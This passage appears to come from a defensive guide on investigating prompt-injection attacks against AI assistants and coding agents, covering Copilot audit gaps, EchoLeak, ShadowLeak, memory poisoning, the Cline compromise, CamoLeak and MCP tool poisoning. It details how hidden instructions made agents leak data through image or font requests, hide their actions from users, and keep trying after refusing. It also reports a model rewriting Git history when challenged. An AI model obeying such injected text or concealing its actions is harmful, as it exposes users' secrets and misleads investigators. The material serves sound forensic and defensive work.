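None of the fields isolates the payload, so the investigator has to open the item to find it. The fields also don't identify who planted it, although the investigator can use an email's identifier to find the message and its stated sender.

AccessedResources is the most useful field in Copilot audit records for tracing, but it was empty at first. *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (Office 365 for IT Pros, May 2024) reported that Microsoft had begun to fill it in.

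If Copilot had handled the supplier emails in the invented log, AccessedResources should have listed E1, E2 and the finance file F1. That would help an investigator a lot when searching a mailbox of 20,000 messages. But all three items would appear in much the same way, as things Copilot had read. F1 might even draw attention away from E2, because the record also includes sensitivity labels and a company is likely to label its finance records.

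### Why a clear flag means little

XPIADetected is the only field that identifies a specific item as the source of an injection. An investigator can start with any item where it is true, but an item where it is false may still contain a payload, because the flag depends on Microsoft's detection working. In EchoLeak, the XPIA classifier did not detect the injection in the email, so a flag set by that classifier would have stayed false for the item that caused the leak.

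Microsoft uses the classifier to keep injections away from the model, so the attacks that do harm will mostly be ones it missed. Its miss rate will therefore tend to be higher among successful attacks than among all attacks, so an investigator who already knows that an attack succeeded should give little weight to a flag set to false.

JailbreakDetected would not have helped with EchoLeak at all, since it applies to the user's prompt, and the employee's question was innocent.

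### Finding the words

The audit log contains no prompts or answers. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft left them out deliberately, for the same reason that the log omits the subject lines and bodies of emails. Prompts can contain confidential information, which an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise collect from the log. The table of events that security teams search in Microsoft Defender omits them too. Lepakshi (2025), in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*, lists the missing prompts and responses as a known gap.

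An investigator has to look elsewhere to read the conversation. Microsoft points to Content Search or the activity explorer in its data security product. Splunk recommends eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal and compliance cases, which requires special permissions and a search aimed at Copilot interactions. Developers can also use an export interface, which Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025) describes alongside the audit log and the compliance records in users' mailboxes.

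These compliance records may be the most useful for tracing. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes raw records that list the files Copilot consulted and store the interaction alongside in Base64. An investigator has to decode the interaction before searching it.

Even the decoded text omits part of the finished prompt. It contains what the user asked, what Copilot answered and references to files, but not the passages Copilot took from those files. In a case like EchoLeak, the investigator would learn that Copilot had read a long email, but not which sections had reached the model.

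### When Copilot left a file out of the log

All this depends on AccessedResources being complete. Microsoft suggests searching the Copilot records to check whether someone used a sensitive file in a prompt. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that such a search could return the wrong result.

Korman describes the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit record correctly listed the file. When he asked for a summary without a link to the file, Copilot still produced one, but the record left the file out. This required no special access or technical skill, and it worked on files he had never opened through Copilot. It could also happen by chance, and Korman was not looking for a flaw when he noticed that the log was unreliable. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer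 of the security firm Zenity, had reported the same behaviour about a year earlier.

Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on August 17. Office 365 for IT Pros then tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document about the problem without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record included the files. This was a single test, but it reproduced the condition that had caused the failure.

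Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether to tell customers. By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and declined to issue a CVE number because it would apply the fix automatically and customers did not need to act. In a call on August 14, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman accepts that Microsoft's policy allows it to withhold a CVE at that rating, but thinks the policy is wrong. Some companies rely on these logs to meet legal requirements, including US rules on health data, and others use them as evidence in lawsuits.

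For tracing, Korman has the better argument. An automatic fix improves only the records that Copilot writes afterwards. A record from June 2025 may still omit a file that Copilot read, and a company that hasn't heard about the problem has no reason to doubt that record.

The flaw was apparently present throughout the months when EchoLeak worked, and EchoLeak's email contained an instruction not to mention the email. If leaving an item out of Copilot's answer also kept it out of the log, that instruction could have hidden the email from both the employee and the investigator. Korman tested files and requests typed by the user, so those tests don't show that this happened with EchoLeak. The possibility still suggests that investigators should be careful with any log entry that depends on what the model wrote.

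### Other missing events

Administrative records can have gaps too. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for companies to build their own agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), from the monitoring company Datadog, describes an August 2025 test in which its researchers changed an agent's settings and waited a day for the log entries to appear. Four kinds of event that Microsoft documented as logged were missing. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation logging, published it and then questioned it anonymously. That conversation would have left no Copilot interaction record, because those records require a signed-in user.

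Microsoft had fixed all four by October 2025. In November, Datadog found that two were again appearing only sometimes or not at all. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Datadog's method would also suit a prompt injection case, although this was not one. Before concluding from a missing log entry that an action did not happen, an investigator can perform the same action on a test account and see whether it produces an entry. The result applies only to the day of the test, since the regression Datadog found shows that a log that works today may not have worked on the day of the incident.

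### SearchLeak, where the payload looked like the user's request

EchoLeak left its payload in the mailbox. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot that carried its payload in a link, so it needed no malicious document or email for Copilot to retrieve.

Copilot's enterprise search page could take a query from the web address that opened it. Varonis, a data security firm, found that Copilot would treat text in that query as instructions. When a victim clicked a prepared link, a real microsoft.com page opened and Copilot immediately began searching their mailbox. It then put the title of an email into the address of an image. Email titles can be valuable to an attacker because they sometimes contain security codes.

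Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any such image into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it and requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The request went to Bing, an approved domain, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's. The Next Web reported that Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on June 4 and rated it critical. Microsoft has since fixed it.

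SearchLeak is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrived in place of the user's request. This could mislead an investigator, since the stored conversation would presumably show the payload as typed by the user. A check on whether the user had asked for the action would then seem to confirm that they had. AccessedResources would list the stolen email and nothing malicious. Of the two detection flags, only JailbreakDetected applies to prompts, and Varonis does not report what that flag recorded.

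The final answer could also mislead, because the image would have become plain text by the time anyone read it, as if the safeguard had worked.

Better evidence may exist outside Copilot, since the victim's browser history and the email or chat message that delivered the link may each contain the full link. Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot search URLs with long encoded queries, particularly queries that contain HTML tags or instructions to embed data in an image URL. If the delivery message still exists, it would also show whether the user wrote the prompt. But the attacker could have sent the link through WhatsApp, where an employer may not have access to the message.

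### ShadowLeak, where the data left from OpenAI's servers

In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the victim's browser made a request that the company had some chance of recording. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which the victim's browser made no such request. The attack targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends several minutes reading many sources and then writes a report. Users could connect Deep Research to their Gmail accounts.

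Radware, a network security company, sent the victim an email that appeared to be about a corporate restructuring. Its HTML could carry instructions in tiny or white text. When the victim asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new employee, it read both the genuine HR message and Radware's email. It then opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained the employee's name and home address in encoded form. The agent's browsing tool ran on OpenAI's computers, so the request did not pass through the victim's machine or company network.

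At first the agent refused, and sometimes it searched for the suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware made progress by naming the browsing tool, telling the agent to keep trying after failures, and presenting Base64 as a way to protect the data. The final version of the attack succeeded in every test, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

Repeated attempts might leave a series of similar requests in OpenAI's records, which would be easier to notice than one. A search of those records for the employee's name would miss the requests because of the encoding. The company would need OpenAI's help to see them, since its own web gateway and the security software on its computers could not have captured them.

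The mailbox would be the most promising place to look. The published version of the email mentions the reader's "assistant tool" and contains the attacker's web address, so a search of the original message source could find either. The email also includes an instruction to add a "compliance status" from the attacker's page to the final report. If the agent complied, the user's report would have contained a line that could not be traced to any genuine source.

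Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged the report on September 3. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reported the fix.

### An instruction saved for later

ShadowLeak's email caused the theft within a single research session. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a slower attack, in which a document planted an instruction in Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory and the instruction took effect in later conversations.

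In the demonstration, a user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. The summary looked normal and ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved a new memory containing an instruction. Whenever Copilot came across a password or code, it was to display it in a page that loaded a font from the attacker's server. In later conversations, the user's browser sent the secret to that server as part of the font request. The user saw only a small "Memory updated" notice under their reply.

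An investigator who examined the conversation in which the password leaked would not find the biography or anything else from outside the company. The request for the font would be a useful clue, because it went straight to the attacker's server rather than through a Microsoft domain. The planted memory would be a better clue, because it contained both the instruction and the attacker's address. Microsoft stores memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where administrators can find them through eDiscovery.

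Tracing the memory back to the document is harder because, according to Microsoft's documentation, changes to memory produce no audit entries. An investigator who could work out when the memory first appeared might check the Copilot records from around that time to see which files Copilot had accessed. If the user has deleted the original chat, the saved memory remains, but the investigator has one less way to trace its source. Embrace The Red also showed that injected text could delete memories, so an attacker might have been able to remove the evidence afterwards.

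Microsoft reported fixing the memory attacks in December 2025 and fixed the leak through fonts on March 5, 2026. It may also address the lack of history. An August 2026 roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) lists a feature, then in development, that would keep past versions of memories for investigations.

ChatGPT had a similar weakness. In January, Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent, an attack that again sent data from OpenAI's servers. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, one version stored its instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability on December 16. Anyone investigating that version would have had to trace a saved instruction to its source without any record of the theft on the company's own network.

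### Evidence left by each attack

The entries below for records left and missing are partly inferences, because the researchers did not publish complete logs from a victim's side.

| Exploit | Injection source | Record left | Record missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outside email with many topic headings | The email; Copilot's stored answer, with the attacker's address in an image link | A reference to the email in the answer; possibly its entry in the audit record |
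| SearchLeak | A link to a real Microsoft page | The link in browser history or the message that delivered it; the payload, stored as if the user had typed it | Any malicious item among the accessed resources; a direct request from the browser to the attacker |
| ShadowLeak | Instructions in an email's HTML | The email, including the attacker's address; any tool records OpenAI kept | Any trace of the theft on the user's machine or the company's network |
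| Copirate 365, memory version | An uploaded document | The saved memory; the browser's request for a font | An audit entry linking the memory to the document |

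## Tracing coding-agent compromises to repository files, issues and rules files

An attack on a coding agent usually leaves the victim with more evidence than an attack on an office assistant. Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository, where the version-control program Git saves each change as a commit with the exact text, a date and an author's name. If an attacker put an instruction in one of the files, the investigator can often recover the version the agent read and find the commit that added the instruction.

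But coding agents also read a lot of text outside the repository's files. On GitHub, the best-known repository host, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, or propose a code change in a pull request. GitHub stores issues and pull request discussions outside Git, and people can edit or delete much of this text.

### What the agent reads without being asked

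A developer may type only one sentence, such as a request to fix a failing test, but the agent's software will often have loaded a rules file before the model sees it. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes rules files as configuration that gives an agent a project's coding standards and architecture, and says that teams share them widely but rarely check them. As the agent works, it may also read README files (a project's introduction), issues and pull-request comments. GitHub (2025) warns that all of these can contain instructions that trick agents into giving away credentials.

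| What the agent reads | When | Where the text may survive | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules file | When a session starts | Commits to the file | Edits that nobody committed |
| README file | While exploring the project | Commits to the file | Edits that nobody committed |
| Issues, pull-request descriptions and comments | When a user or an automated job points to them | The site's edit history; archives of public activity | Deleted text, especially from private projects |
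| Documentation for a dependency (a package the project uses) | When installing or looking up the package | The registry's copy of that version | A web page that has since changed |
| Error output | After a command fails | The session transcript or job log | All of it, if nobody saved the output |

To find out what the agent did with the text, an investigator needs the session transcript. This is a record of the conversation and tool calls that the agent's software saves, often on the developer's machine. Some agents run inside a workflow, a job that GitHub starts automatically after an event such as a new issue. For those agents, the investigator looks in the workflow log.

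Shell history, the list of commands entered in a terminal, normally covers only interactive sessions. Agents mostly run commands non-interactively, so a command that is missing from the history may still have run.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs. On February 17, 2026, an unauthorised person published version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool on npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with broad access to the machine. Researchers have traced the attack most of the way back to a single line of text.

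The first clues were in the registry. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline's earlier releases had come from an automated build on GitHub, with signed statements linking each package to its source code. This release came from an ordinary user account, had no signed statement and contained a new install script. It had about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later.

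These clues showed that someone had used a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder release new versions, but not how they had got it. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had tried to revoke its tokens on February 9, after learning of a security flaw, but had deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked an npm page that listed no active tokens, even though the exposed one was still active. Cline also audited its past releases and found nothing wrong, because nobody had yet used the stolen token to publish anything.

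The flaw was in a workflow that Cline had added on December 21, 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow ran Claude to triage it, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. The triage workflow could not access the publishing tokens, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which could. An attacker who could run code during triage could plant files in that cache for the release job to load.

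In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found signs in the public workflow logs that someone had done this. Several nightly jobs failed between January 31 and February 3 because a cleanup step ended without any output. This rarely happens for benign reasons, and it is a known side effect of Cacheract, a tool Khan wrote to demonstrate cache attacks. Cacheract causes the failure only when its altered file is malformed or incompatible with the build machine, so an attack that ran without errors might not have left this sign. Khan thought the triage workflow was the most obvious way in, but wasn't sure that the attacker had used it.

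In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) then found an issue that fits. It had disappeared from GitHub, but GH Archive, a public archive of GitHub activity, still had its original title. The title began like a performance complaint, followed by an instruction to install a helper package.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 17, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 | npm registry |
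| February 9 | Khan discloses the flaw; Cline removes the workflow but leaves the npm token active | Khan's and Cline's accounts |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail without output | Workflow logs |
| January 28, 03:56 | The attacker closes issue #8904 and renames it "user error" | GH Archive |
| January 28, 03:51 | The attacker opens issue #8904 | GH Archive |
| January 28, 03:39 | The same account makes its own copy of Cline's repository | GH Archive |
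| December 21 | Cline adds the triage workflow | Git commit |

The archive also showed that the attack happened earlier than first reported. *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (Snyk, 2026), an early account, placed the exploitation eight days after Khan's disclosure, when the bad release appeared, but the issue dates from 12 days before the disclosure. Bargury's explanation is that the attacker had been watching Khan's GitHub activity. Khan had tested the flaw in a public copy of Cline's repository.

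The link between the issue title and Claude's action is still inferred. Neither Khan nor Bargury presents a log of the triage agent reading issue #8904 and running the install command. In Khan's own tests, Claude ran the command every time, and the log contained the tool call. This shows that the attack could work, but not that it did on January 28. The attacker's account also opened and closed more issues over the next few days, so the title that succeeded may have been a later one. It is also uncertain whether the same person published version 2.3.0, which Cline attributes only to "a third party". The AI Incident Database describes the actor as having "reportedly" exploited the injection.

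Even so, the injection is by far the best explanation. The title pointed to code in a copy of the repository that the same account had made 12 minutes earlier. An innocent user with a performance problem would have had no reason to prepare that code.

### A salary in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the steps between the injected instructions and the harmful action are visible. The anomalous action was a pull request on a public repository for a Pacman game. The pull request revealed the names of the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. The owner, an invented user, had only asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.

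Invariant published the agent's full trace, which shows that the agent read an issue that contained a request for material about the project's author, then read the private repositories, and then opened the pull request. The user's request didn't cover private repositories, and the pull request contained the kind of personal detail requested in the issue. Invariant doesn't describe a comparison run without the issue, but coincidence seems very unlikely.

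Without the trace, a victim would have a harder time working out what happened. The agent was using the owner's GitHub access, so the pull request would presumably appear under the owner's name, as if they had published their own salary. The private repositories would show where the data came from, as F1 did in the invented log, but not why the agent published it. The owner may not remember any of the tool calls, because many users let the agent act without asking for approval each time.

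### A rules file with invisible text

The attack Karliner describes, demonstrated by the security firm Pillar Security, left even less evidence in the conversation. Pillar put a rules file containing invisible text in a project for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked for a simple HTML page. The page contained an extra line that loaded a script from an attacker's site. Cursor's reply didn't mention this line because the invisible text included an instruction not to. Pillar also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot, but Karliner doesn't report how often it worked on either tool.

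According to Karliner, the attack leaves no trace in the chat history or coding logs that would alert a security team. That may be true of the logs developers normally look at, but the finished prompt would contain the rules file. In Git, the commit that added the HTML page would date the extra line, and the history of the rules file would show when its text last changed. An investigator could decode the invisible characters in that version and search them for the address of the attacker's site. A match would be fairly strong evidence that the line came from the rules file.

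At the time, GitHub's pages for reviewing pull requests didn't display these characters. A maintainer could have read the whole file, seen nothing wrong and approved it, so an approval from that period is weak evidence that a file was clean. GitHub began warning about hidden Unicode text on May 1, 2025.

The payload can also survive in forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts. A fork normally includes the original's commits, so an investigator can trace the file back to the original project. But developers also get rules files from forums, public collections and starter templates. If a developer pastes one into a project, Git records it as a new file under that developer's name, with no link to its source.

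### CamoLeak and the comment nobody could see

An attacker can reach an agent without the project accepting any change to its files. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a 2025 demonstration against Copilot Chat, GitHub's built-in assistant. The researcher hid instructions in a pull-request description, using GitHub's feature for comments that don't appear on the page. When a different user asked about the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions, which included access to private repositories.

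The attack sent out the stolen text through a series of requests for tiny transparent images, with a different image address for each character. The requests went through Camo, GitHub's own image service, so an investigator would need the full addresses, as with EchoLeak. The hidden comment had to contain a table matching each address to a character, so an investigator with the comment and the addresses in order could reconstruct the stolen text exactly.

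It is therefore important to preserve the source text of the description. The repository's owner got the usual notification about the pull request, but it didn't include the hidden comment, so a saved email or a screenshot of the page would only help to date the attack.

There is good evidence that the hidden text caused Copilot's behaviour. The researcher first tried a harmless instruction and saw it take effect for a second account that hadn't written it. The researcher then used the same method to extract an unpublished security flaw from a private project. GitHub reported a fix on August 14, 2025. The fix turned off images in Copilot Chat, which stopped this leak but wouldn't by itself stop Copilot from reading hidden comments.

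Not every product passes such comments to its agent. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) reports that GitHub removed hidden comments from issues before passing the issues to Copilot. The researchers hid their instructions another way and got Copilot to write a pull request containing a backdoor. They left the issue and the pull request online, so anyone can compare the instructions with the resulting code.

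Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting and managing software projects, could also make a coding agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

### Public leaks and clean repositories

Newer cases range from attacks that are almost trivial to trace to attacks where the repository contains no malicious code. Levi's *GitLost* describes a July 2026 demonstration by the security firm Noma. GitHub had introduced workflows in which an agent reads issues and replies to them. Noma opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automated rule assigned the issue to someone, the agent posted the contents of a private repository's README file as a public comment on the issue.

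Here the payload and the stolen text were on the same page, and Levi links to both the issue and the workflow run. The run connects the comment to the event that started it, so an investigator would have little to infer. Noma had to test several variations before one got past GitHub's safeguards. A real attacker who needed several attempts might leave failed issues and runs behind.

The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a weakness in Anthropic's software for running Claude in GitHub workflows. An attacker could edit a trusted user's issue after the workflow had started but before Claude read it, and Claude would then treat the attacker's text as trusted. The event that started the workflow would still contain the harmless version under the trusted user's name, so an investigator would need the issue's edit history, with precise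 times, to find what Claude received.

*Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes another demonstration, in which researchers put the attack in a DNS record, part of the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, rather than on GitHub. Claude Code hit an error, tried to fix it and ended up running the attack, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) attributes the demonstration to 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla.

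A search of that repository's history would find no malicious code. The best evidence would be the transcript, which would show the error message and the commands Claude ran in response. The attacker can change the DNS record afterwards, like a web page, but a company that saves DNS responses might still have the original.

### Where version history fails

The author name and date in a Git commit are unreliable because they come from settings on the author's computer, which anyone can change. GitHub separately records which account uploaded the commit, but that account may not belong to the attacker. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in November 2026.

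People and agents with enough access can also replace a branch's history with a different one, which programmers call a force push. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model rewrote Git history after someone challenged it, though this wasn't an injection case. The old commits often survive for a while on the hosting service or in other developers' copies, so an investigator should collect those copies before anyone synchronises them.

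Forks can make malicious code appear to come from a project that never accepted it. GitHub lets people refer to a commit in a fork through the original repository's name. In the Cline attack, the instruction named Cline's repository, but the code was in the attacker's fork. Someone reading the command in a log could easily take the package for an official one, and a search of Cline's branches wouldn't find the commit.

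A commit number doesn't always identify the code that ran. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces pinned each plugin to a reviewed commit, and the agents requested that commit but never checked that the files they received matched it. An investigator who relied on the commit number could therefore read the reviewed code when the machine had run something else. A hash of the files on disk would have revealed the difference.

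Deleted text is hard to recover. Bargury could recover the title of issue #8904 because Cline's project is public and an outside archive had copied it. A private project has no such archive. The attacker's install script also fetched a second script from another GitHub page that no longer exists. Bargury writes in the main text that the deleted scripts were unrecoverable, but marks the second script as recovered in the list of evidence at the end, so it is unclear how much is known about what it did.

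The machine may also be gone, because GitHub discards its standard build machines after one job. Temporary files, downloaded packages and the contents of memory are lost unless the job copied them elsewhere. A developer's laptop keeps more, but the agent may have changed the files on it. If an agent reads a poisoned rules file, rewrites it and commits only the new version, Git has no copy of the text that caused the problem. The transcript might contain that text if it includes the original file read.

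### Injected instructions and ordinary malicious code

Investigators can't tell from a stolen token whether a model followed an instruction or a program ran on its own. The Cline attack probably involved both. The issue title instructed Claude to install a package, and the package contained an ordinary script that ran without Claude seeing it. Claude's log would have contained the install command but not the theft. Version 2.3.0 of Cline later put OpenClaw on users' machines through an install script that didn't need a model.

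A hidden command in an issue may target an ordinary workflow rather than a coding agent. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises Radware's discovery of at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments on 61 repositories, most posted within 43 minutes on September 1. Each had a command in a hidden comment, much like CamoLeak, but the commands were written for workflows that paste issue text directly into a shell, and they needed no AI agent. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

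An attacker's use of AI doesn't show whether injected instructions caused a compromise. In early 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw, which Datadog says claimed to be an AI agent, attacked the build workflows of several open-source projects. StepSecurity describes one attack in which the workflow ran code from the attacker's pull request, and that code stole a token. This attack used ordinary malicious code rather than injected instructions. But The Next Web reports that the same account also tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based reviewer through a configuration file, so an investigator would have to classify each attack separately.

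A coding agent can run an attacker's command that no model has read. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports eight flaws that could let Git settings in a received repository run commands through seven coding agents. Four were unpatched at publication. If the agent uses Git in such a repository, the attacker's program may start, and it will look as if the agent started it.

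The investigator can separate these cases by comparing the agent's log with the operating system's records. Process records list each program that started and which program launched it, and network records list the connections each program made. The entries below are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Case | What the agent's log would contain | What system records would add |
|---|---|---|
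| Cline's triage agent | The issue title and an install command | The package's script and the server it contacted |
| A developer installs Cline 2.3.0 by hand | Nothing | An install script that starts a second installation |
| Malicious Git settings | A routine action that uses Git | A program that Git launched and the agent never requested |
| Commands hidden in issues, September 2026 | Nothing | The workflow's shell running text from the issue |

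If a harmful command appears in the system records but not in the agent's log, code probably ran it without the agent requesting it. If the agent did request the command, the investigator still has to find out why, because the agent may have been following the user's instructions rather than injected ones. For example, the user may have told it to install the project's dependencies, one of which was malicious.

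Process records can miss a theft that happens inside the agent's own software. In June 2026, Microsoft reported that Claude Code's GitHub workflow hid secrets from shell commands but not from the agent's file-reading tool, which could open a system file containing an API key. Reading a file this way needn't start a new program, so a list of processes might show nothing unusual. The read would appear in the tool call or a record of opened files. Anthropic has since blocked access to the file. Microsoft began the research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories.

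Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category. Pillar Security's account of the hackerbot-claw campaign describes an attack that used a plain-language prompt instead of conventional exploit code and relied on the developer's own AI assistant to carry it out. If malicious software starts an assistant and gives it such a prompt, the process records will point to the software, while the assistant's transcript will contain the instruction. An investigator who checks only one of these sources will miss part of the attack and may leave that part on the machine.

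These records may still exist on a developer's machine after the incident, but on a temporary build machine someone has to arrange beforehand to save them. StepSecurity sells a monitor that records network calls, file changes and the programs that run during GitHub jobs, and Likhith recommends it for catching compromised packages. The same records would help trace an injection, but only if the monitor was already running when the agent read the issue.

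## Poisoned and silently changed tool descriptions

Logs usually record when an agent opens an email or a repository file, but they often omit tool descriptions because the agent's software loads them before the agent calls any tool. An attacker who writes a tool's description can use it to change what the agent does, even if the agent never uses that tool.

### How a description reaches the model

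Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A server offers tools, such as one that sends email, and a client (the part of the agent's software that talks to the server) asks for a list of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, describes each entry as having a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts and can describe each one. The client adds these definitions to the context so that the model can choose a tool and fill in its parameters.

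The specification's example is a weather tool described as "Get current weather information for a location". The protocol doesn't restrict a description's length or content, so an attacker could add a paragraph of instructions after that sentence. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined the code of 11 popular agent frameworks and found that all of them passed descriptions to the model without checking them.

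In these attacks, the injection source is a tool definition, and the injection point is when the client loads the tool list. This usually happens before the user's first request, so a log that starts with the first tool call misses the injection.

### The server that never appears in the log

Suppose the company in the invented log connects its agent to two MCP servers. The company's email provider runs one, which offers a send_email tool. A stranger runs the other, which offers convert_currency. The description of convert_currency begins normally and then adds a rule that all payment emails must go to a "relay" address. A user asks the agent to email a supplier to confirm a payment.

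| Event | Server involved | What an ordinary log contains |
|---|---|---|
| The client loads the tool lists | Both | Nothing |
| The user makes a request | None | "Email the supplier to confirm the payment" |
| The agent calls send_email | Mail server | The confirmation, addressed to the relay |

An investigator who starts from the tool that sent the emails will suspect the mail server. The company might then replace the mail server and keep the currency server, which would continue to redirect emails.

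The relay address was already in the call the model requested, so comparing that call with the email that went out would rule out the mail server as the source. The address isn't in the user's request, and the agent hadn't retrieved anything. Without the tool list, the investigator could easily conclude that the model made the address up, but a search of the list would find it in the description of convert_currency.

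### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" and described two experiments on the code editor Cursor. Both used a tool that supposedly added two numbers.

In the first experiment, the tool had an extra parameter called "sidenote". The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private SSH key and a file of credentials, pass them in the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. This version of the attack is fairly easy to trace from a complete log, because the stolen text is in the arguments of a call to the malicious tool. The user was less likely to notice the theft, because Cursor's confirmation window hid most of the arguments.

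In the second experiment, which resembles the currency example, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server that could send email. The description of the adding tool contained a rule that all emails must go to the attacker's address, and the agent followed this rule even when the user named a different recipient. The change appeared only in the arguments of the email call, not in the agent's replies. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It published code for repeating the experiments but gave no success rates.

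It also described a variant called a rug pull, in which a server offers a harmless tool description, waits for the user to approve it, and then replaces it with a malicious one. An attacker who combines this with shadowing can use the approved server to redirect emails, even if that server never appears in the conversation.

A user's approval may mean little even when a tool's description stays the same. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients and found that five did no automatic checks of tool definitions. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter when asking for approval, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long values. An investigator who finds a recorded approval click therefore still has to find out what was on the screen.

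### How often models comply

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is the first large benchmark of tool poisoning, built from 353 genuine tools on 45 real MCP servers. Each of its 1,348 cases pairs an innocent request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put that tool's description in the model's prompt alongside those of the server's genuine tools, then recorded which call the model requested. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do the harm, so in every success the log would show the harmful call going to a genuine tool instead of the poisoned one.

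| Type of attack | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a parameter of a call the user wanted | An email goes to a different recipient | 46.7% |
| Adding a harmful call when the user asks for the poisoned tool's function | A request for the time leads to a file being read | 36.7% |
| Adding a harmful call when the user asks for something else | Creating a file leads to a private key being read | 26.7% |

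The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Changing a parameter worked best, and these attacks are harder to trace because they add no unexpected call to the log. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts these as failures because they aren't stealthy, but a real attacker might still have benefited from them. Investigators could at least identify the right server from the call.

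MCPTox also tested tool descriptions containing attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts instructions in tool results. On one model, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. The paper suggests that the older texts failed because they ordered an action without specifying when to take it. If so, an investigator reading a long tool list should look for conditions as well as commands, especially conditions that mention another tool or an unrelated kind of task.

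MCPTox measured only the tool calls that models generated, without running them. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli let the calls run. They tested 12 configurations (the 11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain API) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, using their own server as the attacker's. Excluding errors and skipped tests, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs (22.9%), including runs where a call only attempted a leak. In 742 runs a request reached the attacker's server, and in 255 of those it contained the planted secret.

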